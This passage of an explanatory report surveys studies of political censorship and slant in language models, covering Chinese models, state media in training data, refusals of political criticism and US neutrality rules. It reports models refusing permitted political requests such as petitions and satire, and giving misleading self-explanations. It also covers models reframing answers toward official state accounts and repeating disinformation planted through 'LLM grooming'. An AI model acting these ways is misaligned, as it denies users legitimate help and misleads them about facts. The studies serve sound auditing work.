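Pan and Xu then looked separately at the 30 least sensitive questions, about subjects that people in China can discuss publicly or on which the official position is well known. They picked these by judgement and confirmed that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on them. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was considerably smaller on these questions. They also asked the questions in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and foreign models.

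Pan and Xu questioned seven of the nine models in 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025, so the percentages describe products that have since been replaced several times. The study also undercounts censorship, because it counted a reply as a refusal only if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", which excludes long evasive answers. It misses censorship specific to consumer products because Pan and Xu queried the models through developer interfaces. In the consumer version of Ernie Bot, they saw some questions trigger a suggestion to change the subject, after which the conversation disappeared.

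### From refusal to reframing

Users who get a refusal at least know that they have reached a limit. A model can instead answer fluently with the official account, which is called reframing. The Chinese tests allow this, since a developer can satisfy the rule against refusing permitted questions by training the model to give approved answers.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for something similar in DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In February and March 2025 they asked it, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics on which the authorities had suppressed at least one article. Only 12 topics produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, about 11%, the visible reasoning used words from the topic but the final answer used none. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and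 history, and never with technology or the environment. It also never happened with 20 comparison topics from outside China, including internet censorship in Iran.

In the 72 cases, the model started on the subject and then dropped it. This does not show that it had learned the suppressed facts, because Qiu and colleagues searched for words taken from the question. The count also probably includes polite refusals, which would also lack those words. That may partly explain why their count of outright refusals is so far below Pan and Xu's 36% for DeepSeek.

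The researchers also fed R1's reasoning to a second DeepSeek model and compared that model's reply with R1's real answer. Words such as "government", "transparency" and "data" were often missing from the real answers, but so were "dimension" and "core", which look more like words from an outline than censored content. This part of the study is weak evidence of censorship, particularly because both models came from the same company.

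The strongest evidence of a move towards reframing comes from models that describe pictures. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven Chinese and two Western models on 200 images, ranging from the man who stood in front of tanks in Beijing in 1989 to standard portraits of Mao, and collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, marked separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it advanced the government's account. One answer described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade", and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

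Four of the models were successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen, released between August 2024 and November 2025:

| Model | Answers that refused | Answers that advanced the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Measuring only refusals would make it look as if Qwen had become more open. Software that searches for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals but under 5% of the reframed answers.

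Four versions are too few to establish a trend statistically, and Yang and colleagues present the change as a description of one product line. The versions also differed in size and design, and the newer ones wrote about four times as much, which gave them more room for official phrases. Newer models might also reframe more simply because they recognize more photographs, since a model can't repeat the official story about a picture it doesn't recognize. When the researchers named the subject in words instead of showing a picture, reframing rose from about 10% of answers to 36.5%.

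Reframing is also a matter of judgement, and three human experts agreed only moderately on which answers qualified. The AI judges were stricter and missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts had flagged, so the true rates may well be higher. With Claude as judge, Chinese models reframed 3.2 times as often as the two Western ones. The ratio fell to 1.6 with GPT-5.5 as judge, and that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. All nine models were small enough to run on a home computer, so the figures may not apply to the largest Chinese models.

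Yang and colleagues argue that reframing is worse for users than refusal, because users who receive a reframed answer have no reason to look elsewhere. This is plausible, but the study tested models and did not measure how the answers affected people's beliefs.

### The same petition in China and abroad

Most audits compare models that differ in many ways at once. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how the same model responds to versions of a request that differ by a few words. The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some asked for help organizing other people, for example in a petition or a strike, and others asked for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. Half supported a government policy and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions, set in Chinese cities,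 foreign cities or invented ones.

When tested in English, four recent Chinese systems (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of the same requests set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

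The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to mobilize people, compared with 33% of requests to express a view. They refused 54% of requests to mobilize people even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were stricter than those censors, since they also refused 42% of requests to criticize a policy without organizing anyone.

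In Chinese, the models refused outright less often than in English and deflected more, for example by recommending official channels. Deflections made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. The models refused requests set in China more often than requests set elsewhere, by about 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as refusals closed only part of the difference between the two languages. An English-only audit can therefore give a poor picture of what Chinese users see.

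Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are especially reluctant to answer harmful political requests, compared with other harmful requests. The difference from American models was 18 points in the expected direction, but with only eight models it could easily have arisen by chance, and it vanished when they left out two permissive American ones. Where a model comes from is a poor guide to how cautious it is in general, though Chinese models are much more distinctive in how they treat China.

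*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) found that political training can affect answers about other countries too. CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models the same 40 descriptive questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and the "community with a shared future for mankind". On the ten most affected topics, such official material displaced much of the response in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. Qwen's rate hardly changed between languages, while GLM-5's rose from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin.

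CEIAS concluded that the topic triggers this behaviour, whichever country the question names. Liu and colleagues found that the country matters a great deal, but they asked for help with political action, whereas CEIAS asked for information. A model could easily have learned both to avoid helping to organize people in China and to recite set phrases whenever human rights come up. The CEIAS figures are rougher, because each question ran only once in each language and a single AI model did the scoring. The questions also went through an intermediary, OpenRouter, whose suppliers may add instructions.

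### Which explanation fits

The Chinese government's legal requirements may have caused these patterns. Other possible causes are Chinese developers' weaker technology, their customers' preferences, and training text that censors had already filtered.

Weak technology is the easiest of these explanations to rule out. A model that can plan a petition in Canada has the skill to plan one in China. Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four did so without objecting, and they recognized criticism that involved no organizing 95% of the time. They could therefore tell criticism from organizing, even though their refusals didn't follow that distinction.

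Customer demand doesn't explain these refusals well either. Some users may like patriotic answers, but probably few want a chatbot that won't help organize a rally in favour of government policy. A company worried about its regulator, however, has an obvious reason to avoid helping anyone gather a crowd, whatever the cause. Demand could still explain some of the blander answers, since companies and state offices in China presumably prefer an assistant that won't embarrass them.

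Censored training text probably explains part of the pattern. Yang and colleagues found that asking in Chinese increased reframing in every model, including the two Western ones, from Mistral and Meta, where it rose from 1.6% to 6.4% of answers. Those companies did not train their models to satisfy the CAC, so the most likely source is the models' Chinese training text, some of which comes from state media. But censored text cannot easily explain why Chinese models refuse English questions so much more often than foreign models do. It also does not fit Bladon and Bent's finding that Qwen 2.5 was neutral on disputes between countries until post-training. This explanation also partly overlaps with legal command, because the standard requires developers to filter their training text for the same political risks.

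Legal command is the best-supported explanation, and most of the evidence for it comes from documents. The law sets the content rules, the standard sets the pass marks, and the CAC has described changes that companies made under its supervision. The audits fit this explanation, since the differences are largest on the subjects that the rules protect. Pan and Xu also note that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested from before the 2023 measures, refused least often, but this is weak evidence because it is a single model and came from a university. Nobody has compared two versions of a model that differ only in whether the developer had to obey the rules, and Pan and Xu, Yang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all say that their studies cannot prove that regulation caused the behaviour.

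The American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment also refused 23% of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere, although no Chinese regulator approves them. One possible reason is the risk to the user, since organizing a strike in China can be dangerous. If Chinese models respond to that risk in the same way, other causes would account for perhaps 39 of the 62 points.

The command also does not explain everything the models withhold. No published rule requires DeepSeek to refuse travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, as it did when Pan and Xu asked. They suspect it refused because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao. Over-compliance is a likely explanation for cases like this. A forbidden answer can get a service suspended, while a needless refusal has little consequence as long as the total stays under 5%. Liu and colleagues consider such precaution plausible,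 but they could not separate it from side effects of ordinary safety training in their experiment.

### When the weights leave China

Many Chinese models are open-weight. Running one abroad removes any censorship on the developer's servers, such as the error messages that DeepSeek's interface returned to Qiu and colleagues, but not what the model learned in training. Yang and colleagues worked only with released weights and still found the reframing. CEIAS also describes research that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 when the model ran locally.

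A company that knows about the problem can redo some of the model's post-training and test the result on political questions. It should check for reframing as well as refusals, because a model that has learned to stop saying "I cannot" might give the official account instead. It may also need to supply facts that the developer filtered out of pretraining. But a company that wants the model for coding or customer service may never check for the problem. Pan and Xu mention GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Qwen, which raised concerns about censorship and bias.

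The 2023 measures cover services to the public in mainland China, so they do not explain why a model for foreign users should carry the restrictions. The simplest explanation is that training one model for everyone is cheaper than training two. If so, the Chinese government influences answers abroad without having to order it. The new framework extends to open-source models, which could make that influence more deliberate, depending on how officials apply the framework.

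Evidence about China cannot be treated as evidence about other authoritarian states. CEIAS included Russia, Iran and Vietnam in its test, but only as countries for Chinese models to describe. Neither its results nor those of the other audits here show how models built in those three countries behave.

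## How states shape models they do not control

A government that controls its country's media may influence foreign AI models even if it has never thought about them. Chinese officials cannot order OpenAI or Anthropic to retrain a model, but they can decide what Chinese newspapers print, and American developers train their models partly on the Chinese-language web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) tested this idea in six linked studies.

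The researchers focused on state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or curated, whichever outlet prints it. They had two collections from China, one of 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and one of 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

### Six studies of one chain

The researchers first looked for this text in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article to suggest copying. Over 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. That is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia, or 12 times the number when counting copies of Wikipedia text found on other sites. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders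 or institutions, as many as 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked state outlets would still take in most of this text. This is direct evidence about CulturaX, but not about the training data of OpenAI and Anthropic, which they do not publish.

Models can recite passages that occur often in their training data, so the team used recitation to test whether commercial models were trained on the text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave several GPT and Claude models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web. The text was therefore very probably in their training data. The test doesn't show how much of it was there, or whether it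 affected the models' answers to anything else.

The third study was the only one to change a model's training data. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text, and gave it extra pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. After as few as 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had a similar but smaller effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that it is not and described a system that "fully reflects people's democracy", while the version trained on ordinary web pages still answered that China is autocratic.

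This experiment shows that scripted news can cause a slant, and that training on more Chinese text does not alone explain it. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to commercial models, because Llama was trained on the state's text last, and recent training tends to influence a model more than earlier training. A commercial developer would mix the same articles into a much larger body of text and then do far more post-training.

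If commercial models had picked up the slant in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one prompted in Chinese and one in English. They saw both answers in a single language, so they could not tell which was which. They chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. On questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When an AI model judged the answers, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

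Only the language of the prompt differed within each pair, so it must have caused the difference. It is less certain why Chinese has this effect. Even people who have never read a government script may write more warmly about their own country in their own language than foreigners do in English. Censors also delete criticism, which would make the remaining text more favorable even if the state had written none of it.

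The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions from real people, using 822 prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again favoured China more in Chinese, so the result doesn't depend on oddly worded test questions. In a wider sample of political requests from WildChat, 30% sought information or an opinion. Half asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work, so some of the slant may reach readers who never used a chatbot.

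In the last study, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured the people in power, compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the freest media, the answers differed little between the two languages, or were slightly more critical in the local one.

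This is a correlation, and governments that control the press also differ from others in wealth, education and how much their citizens write online. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so a general tendency to give blander, more polite answers in languages the models know badly, such as Turkmen, cannot explain it.

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and the models it tested were obsolete by the time it came out, so the team repeated its analyses with newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers in Good Authority, reports that the pattern across countries also holds for GPT-5.5.

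Strong evidence shows that training data includes state-coordinated text and that such text can slant a model. The claim that it slanted GPT and Claude is an inference. The researchers call it the best explanation for all six studies, and it is more convincing than its rivals because it predicts the result in China, the result in other countries and the result of the Llama experiment. The researchers found no evidence that any government was trying to influence the models. If the inference is right, the developers inherited the slant from their training data.

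A government's influence on models it does not control should be greatest where it publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and faces little competition from other text in the language. Authoritarian states may also benefit because their media are often free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access and some are suing AI companies for using their work.

### Which leaders a model will mock

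Waight and colleagues measured slant in how models describe a government. Models can also decline to help people criticize one. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of this. The Board, a group of outside experts, rules on disputes about what Meta removes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta pays for it through an irrevocable trust with separate trustees. The Board says that Meta had no part in the research and that an outside firm, Duco Advisors, reviewed it. Meta competes with the other companies in the test, but its own model did not perform well.

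The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it picked four targets, such as a named leader and the government as a whole. It sent ten models seven kinds of request about every target, five times each, and collected 13,524 usable replies. It ran the tests in English in March 2026 from an internet address in Australia, using developer interfaces with the cloud providers' extra safety filters turned off.

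Two of the requests asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 34% of these requests about the restrictive places and 14% about the others. After allowing for differences between models, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. Because the comparison covered only ten places, the plausible range is wide, from 2.8 to 27 times.

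The average hides large differences, as the refusal rates of eight of the models show:

| Model | Developer | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
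| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 made all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but refused all five against Xi Jinping. It also refused four of five against Turkey's president, once incorrectly saying that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king. The Board warns that a model's explanation for its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause, and that users may believe it anyway.

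The other five requests produced no such gap in refusals. The models declined to give a yes-or-no opinion on a government 41% of the time for both groups, and they nearly always refused to justify or joke about violence. When they did give opinions, they more often recommended supporting the governments of the permissive places, and more often said there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Risk came up in the accompanying reasoning for 57% of those anti-protest replies, compared with 12% for the permissive places, so many of the models seem to have been trying to protect the user rather than deferring to the government.

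The Board says it cannot determine the cause, but suggests training text, side effects of post-training, companies' caution about legal liability, or some combination of these. Concern for the user's safety deserves more weight than the Board gives it. The flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume that the user was in Riyadh and might be arrested. The Board worries about a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants a flyer against the Saudi government, but it did not test that request. Concern for the user's safety could also explain Liu and colleagues' finding that American models sometimes refuse to help with political activity set in China.

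Safety explains the refusals of limericks less well, since a request for a rhyme about a king is a weaker sign that the user will be out in the street. The models did generally refuse limericks less often than flyers. Taiwan fits poorly with the idea that models apply local law. It protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, mainly because of Anthropic's models. The contrast between Google's two models suggests that post-training matters a great deal, because the company presumably trained both on similar web text.

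The companies have said little. In *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press that several had not immediately replied to questions about the Board's findings. A month later, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Meta had declined to comment to Fortune and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not responded. The Board wants developers to tell the public about government requests that affect their models. Without that disclosure, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a company that gave in to a government from one whose model is just overly cautious.

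### Language or country of origin

Waight and colleagues found that the language of a question matters, whereas Pan and Xu found that the country a model comes from matters much more. Both can be true because they made different comparisons. Suppose models are scored from 0 to 100 on how favourably they describe the Chinese government. An American model might score 30 in English and 45 in Chinese, and a Chinese model 80 and 85. Testing only the American model would show a clear language effect of 15 points, but comparing the two models would show a much larger gap between them, of 50 points in English and 40 in Chinese.

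Those numbers are invented, but Waight and colleagues' own results follow the same pattern. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the prompts, in Chinese and in English. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found both effects in a single test of nine models on 24 issues. Switching the language changed the models' positions more than any other change to the prompt, but DeepSeek still consistently supported the Chinese government, while the other models mostly took the opposite side.

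The subject also matters. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Pan and Xu's conclusion. The researchers had 11 models write about 14 topics, such as immigration, gender and renewable energy, in 16 languages. Each model wrote passages for a position, against it, and neutrally, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for only 12%.

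Few governments punish a developer for how its model describes renewable energy. Developers have no official line to enforce on most of these topics, so the text available in each language can affect the answers more. The measure also captures where a model places the middle of a debate rather than how much it praises a government. Both effects were small compared with the effect of wording. Differently worded requests within one language, topic and model produced 88% of all the variation, so an audit that uses only one wording per question can easily mislead.

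The language of a prompt does not always have a measurable effect. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences when its prompts about disputes between countries were translated from English into Russian, French or Chinese. In Bladon and Bent's test, Chinese prompts moved five of seven post-trained models towards China, which could easily be chance. Qwen, already strongly pro-Chinese in English, became somewhat less so in Chinese. The French model Mistral favoured France only when prompted in French, but it often failed to give a usable answer in English, so the comparison is shaky.

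A plausible explanation is that pretraining gives a model somewhat different views in different languages, and post-training then adds the developer's preferences in all of them. China can influence American models mainly through pretraining. It can influence Chinese models through both stages, and its legal power over post-training appears to have the larger effect on the subjects China cares about most.

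### Planting text for chatbots to find

A government that knows published text affects chatbots can publish text to influence them. The text can reach a chatbot slowly, through a later model's training data, or quickly, through web search. People call this LLM grooming, by analogy with the way an abuser gradually wins a victim's trust.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. The sites repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a model for European languages, reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the network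 seemed designed to reach chatbots rather than people, though this purpose is inferred from how the sites behave.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. The figure spread widely, but later tests found much lower rates. UTS (2025), from the University of Technology Sydney, describes one that gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin claims. In that test, 5% of the replies repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites.

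The largest test so far is from December 2026. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with a Kremlin narrative, and the share was even lower for questions based on ordinary news. When models presented the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time. They occasionally cited the Pravda network, but cited reliable news far more often. Greene and Shapiro attribute earlier alarm to small sets of hand-picked questions.

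Their averages could still hide poor results on obscure subjects. If no reputable outlet has covered a claim, perhaps because it was invented recently, a search may return only pages that promote it. Researchers call such a gap a data void. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately looked for these gaps. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. This figure measures how models do on their worst subjects, not how often people ask about those subjects.

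The British think tank Demos found results between these extremes when it examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded the organization, which the European Union has sanctioned. About one in six answers supported or strengthened its claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) ("AI reproduces Russian fakes"). In one case, a Mistral model confirmed a false story that Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations. Mistral replied that it takes disinformation extremely seriously. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of sources, cites them and filters harmful content.

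These tests all focus on disputed claims. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) instead examined what voters would see. Working for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, they collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations were to the covert Pravda network. Most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

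The share did not rise as the election approached, and the researchers found a similar pattern in Russian-language answers about Sweden's election (20.9%). They therefore attribute it mainly to how the assistants choose sources in Russian, not to a campaign aimed at Latvia. The answers were generally factual but seldom told readers that a source was state-owned. Russia's ordinary, openly published media got far more exposure through these assistants than the secretive network that has caused most of the worry. Waight and colleagues found something similar for China, except that the text reached the models through training instead of search.

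A government could also hire marketing firms to publish pages that chatbots are likely to find, much as companies already pay to rise in search results. None of these audits shows whether that would work. To find out, researchers would have to record a chatbot's answers before and after a campaign of known size, and compare any change with the change in its answers on subjects the campaign did not cover. The data-void results suggest that the spending would have the most effect on a subject nobody else writes about.

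Developers can try to keep planted text out. The TildeOpen team removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law restricts what people there can publish on some subjects. Blocking a list of sites is simple and easy to explain, but it misses copies on other sites, which made up most of the Chinese state text in CulturaX. Filtering by topic catches more copies, but it requires the developer to decide which Russian writing on a political subject its model may learn from. Ball and Hackemann's warning about filters that remove viewpoints applies to that decision too.

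## Pressure on chatbot answers from democratic governments

Elected governments can also try to influence what chatbots tell people, and the United States government has written rules about it. These rules deal with the content of the answers, whereas the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic concerned what the military could do with Claude. Officials present the rules as a way to keep political slant out of AI models, but critics fear that they will introduce a different one.

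### Neutrality as a condition of sale

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It gives examples of models that, in the administration's view, put ideology before accuracy. In one example, a model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied when asked to do so for people of other races.

The order covers only models that federal agencies buy, and it advises the government to be "hesitant to regulate" models on the private market. But at the signing, Trump encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

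Agencies received their instructions on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04 from Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the order's two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
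- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The memo doesn't define ideological dogma or set a test. Each American agency collects documents from the supplier and decides for itself whether the model complies, whereas Chinese assessors have question banks and pass marks.

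Agencies must ask every supplier for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Large developers probably have most of this already. An agency that wants more reassurance, for instance because the public will use the model, can ask for the system prompt, the types of output its filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. It can also ask what the developer changed to satisfy any government other than the federal one, such as Colorado's or China's.

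A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract, though a single bad answer would not be enough. Vought tells agencies to secure this power by making the relevant requirements conditions of eligibility and payment.

The exemption for national security systems leaves a large gap, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Nextgov's *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did not push for Grok to be more neutral as a condition of purchase, even though Grok's answers had shifted towards Elon Musk's political beliefs. The memo also exempts models that agencies get under free open-source licences, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

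A rule about government purchases could still affect the chatbots the public uses. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal think tank, predicted that the order would promote censorship and degrade access to information online. This could happen if a developer retrained the model it sells to everyone, but a separate system prompt for government customers would not change other users' answers.

### The theory that hidden steering is deception

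The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, has proposed a policy that would also apply to the private market. In December 2025 Trump told the agency to explain when state laws that alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models conflict with that ban. The commissioners voted 2-0 to seek comments on a proposed statement, which the FTC (2026) released on 1 July.

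Its reasoning, which the law firm ZwillGen sets out in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), goes roughly as follows:

1. AI companies lead users to expect the most accurate and useful answer that the technology allows, through their advertising and through the kind of product they sell.
2. A company that deliberately steers its model towards some other objective makes the answers worse by that standard.
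3. Users rely on the answers and rarely check them, so a company that keeps quiet about the steering misleads them.
4. The company has therefore deceived consumers, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids.
5. A state law that required such steering would conflict with federal law and give way to it.

The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary hallucinations don't count, because nobody intends them. The FTC also exempts cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the Constitution does not protect. A company can avoid liability by telling users about its other objectives, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

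Changing answers in response to political or public pressure could also be deceptive, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). If the FTC applied this standard evenly, a company that quietly adjusted its chatbot to please the White House would be breaking the law.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is not binding law. It was still a proposal at the end of August 2026, when its Federal Register entry gave no effective date, and no final version appears to have followed. The FTC can sue a company for deception without a final version, but a court would then have to decide whether the FTC's legal theory is right.

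### Colorado's law as the test case

The FTC cites Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as its example of a state law that could cause deceptive steering. The original version required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. xAI sued in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court blocked enforcement. In May Colorado replaced the act with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, as PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports. The FTC acknowledges the revision but says the new act "poses many of the same concerns". A developer might distort accurate outputs to avoid liability if a customer uses them to discriminate.

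The weakest part of the FTC's case is its claim that Colorado's law conflicts with federal law. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) points out that a company could obey Colorado's law and tell its users that it had done so, in which case nobody would be deceived and the two laws would not conflict. The FTC could reply that the state law still interferes with the federal one because it pushes developers to make changes that are hard to explain fully. But Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called this kind of argument "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

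The Colorado law also has little to do with political answers. It covers software that helps decide who gets a loan, and a company could comply with it without changing anything its chatbot tells a student about slavery or immigration.

### Do users expect accuracy, and does steering depart from it?

The FTC tries to show what users expect by quoting advertisements, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as "truth-seeking". Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026), object that these are different promises and that the FTC cites no survey of users. The FTC's evidence is thin, but its claim is plausible for simple facts. Someone who asks when a war began surely expects the chatbot to try to get the date right, but it is much less clear what they expect when they ask whether the war was just.

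A deeper objection is that no stage of training is neutral, so steering a model doesn't move it away from a neutral starting point. Most of the base models that Ceron and colleagues tested already reflected the political leanings of their training data, and post-training adds the judgments of whoever chooses which answers to reward.

ZwillGen adds that many questions have no single best answer. Its lawyers asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All the chatbots chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. ZwillGen also argues that correcting bias can make a system more accurate. For example, early facial recognition worked well on white men but worse on other people, and better training data improved it.

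These objections defeat the idea that a model is truthful until developers interfere with it, but they don't defeat a narrower version of the FTC's argument. A developer can know what the evidence supports on a factual question and still train its model to give a different answer. An internal memo ordering this would be good evidence of steering, even without a neutral model for comparison.

The narrower version of the theory, however, doesn't cover a company that does nothing about a strong inherited slant, because that company hasn't steered anything. If it quietly corrected the slant, it would be changing its answers on purpose, and would be safe only if the FTC agreed that the new answers were more accurate.

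The claim that silence misleads also has a legal difficulty. Moriarty cites an earlier case, *International Harvester*, in which the FTC declined to treat a pure omission as deceptive because almost any silence could then count as deception. The FTC therefore has to argue that selling a chatbot implies a promise that its answers are free of ideology. If courts accepted this argument, the same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that recommends products to benefit paid partners.

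### Who decides what is accurate

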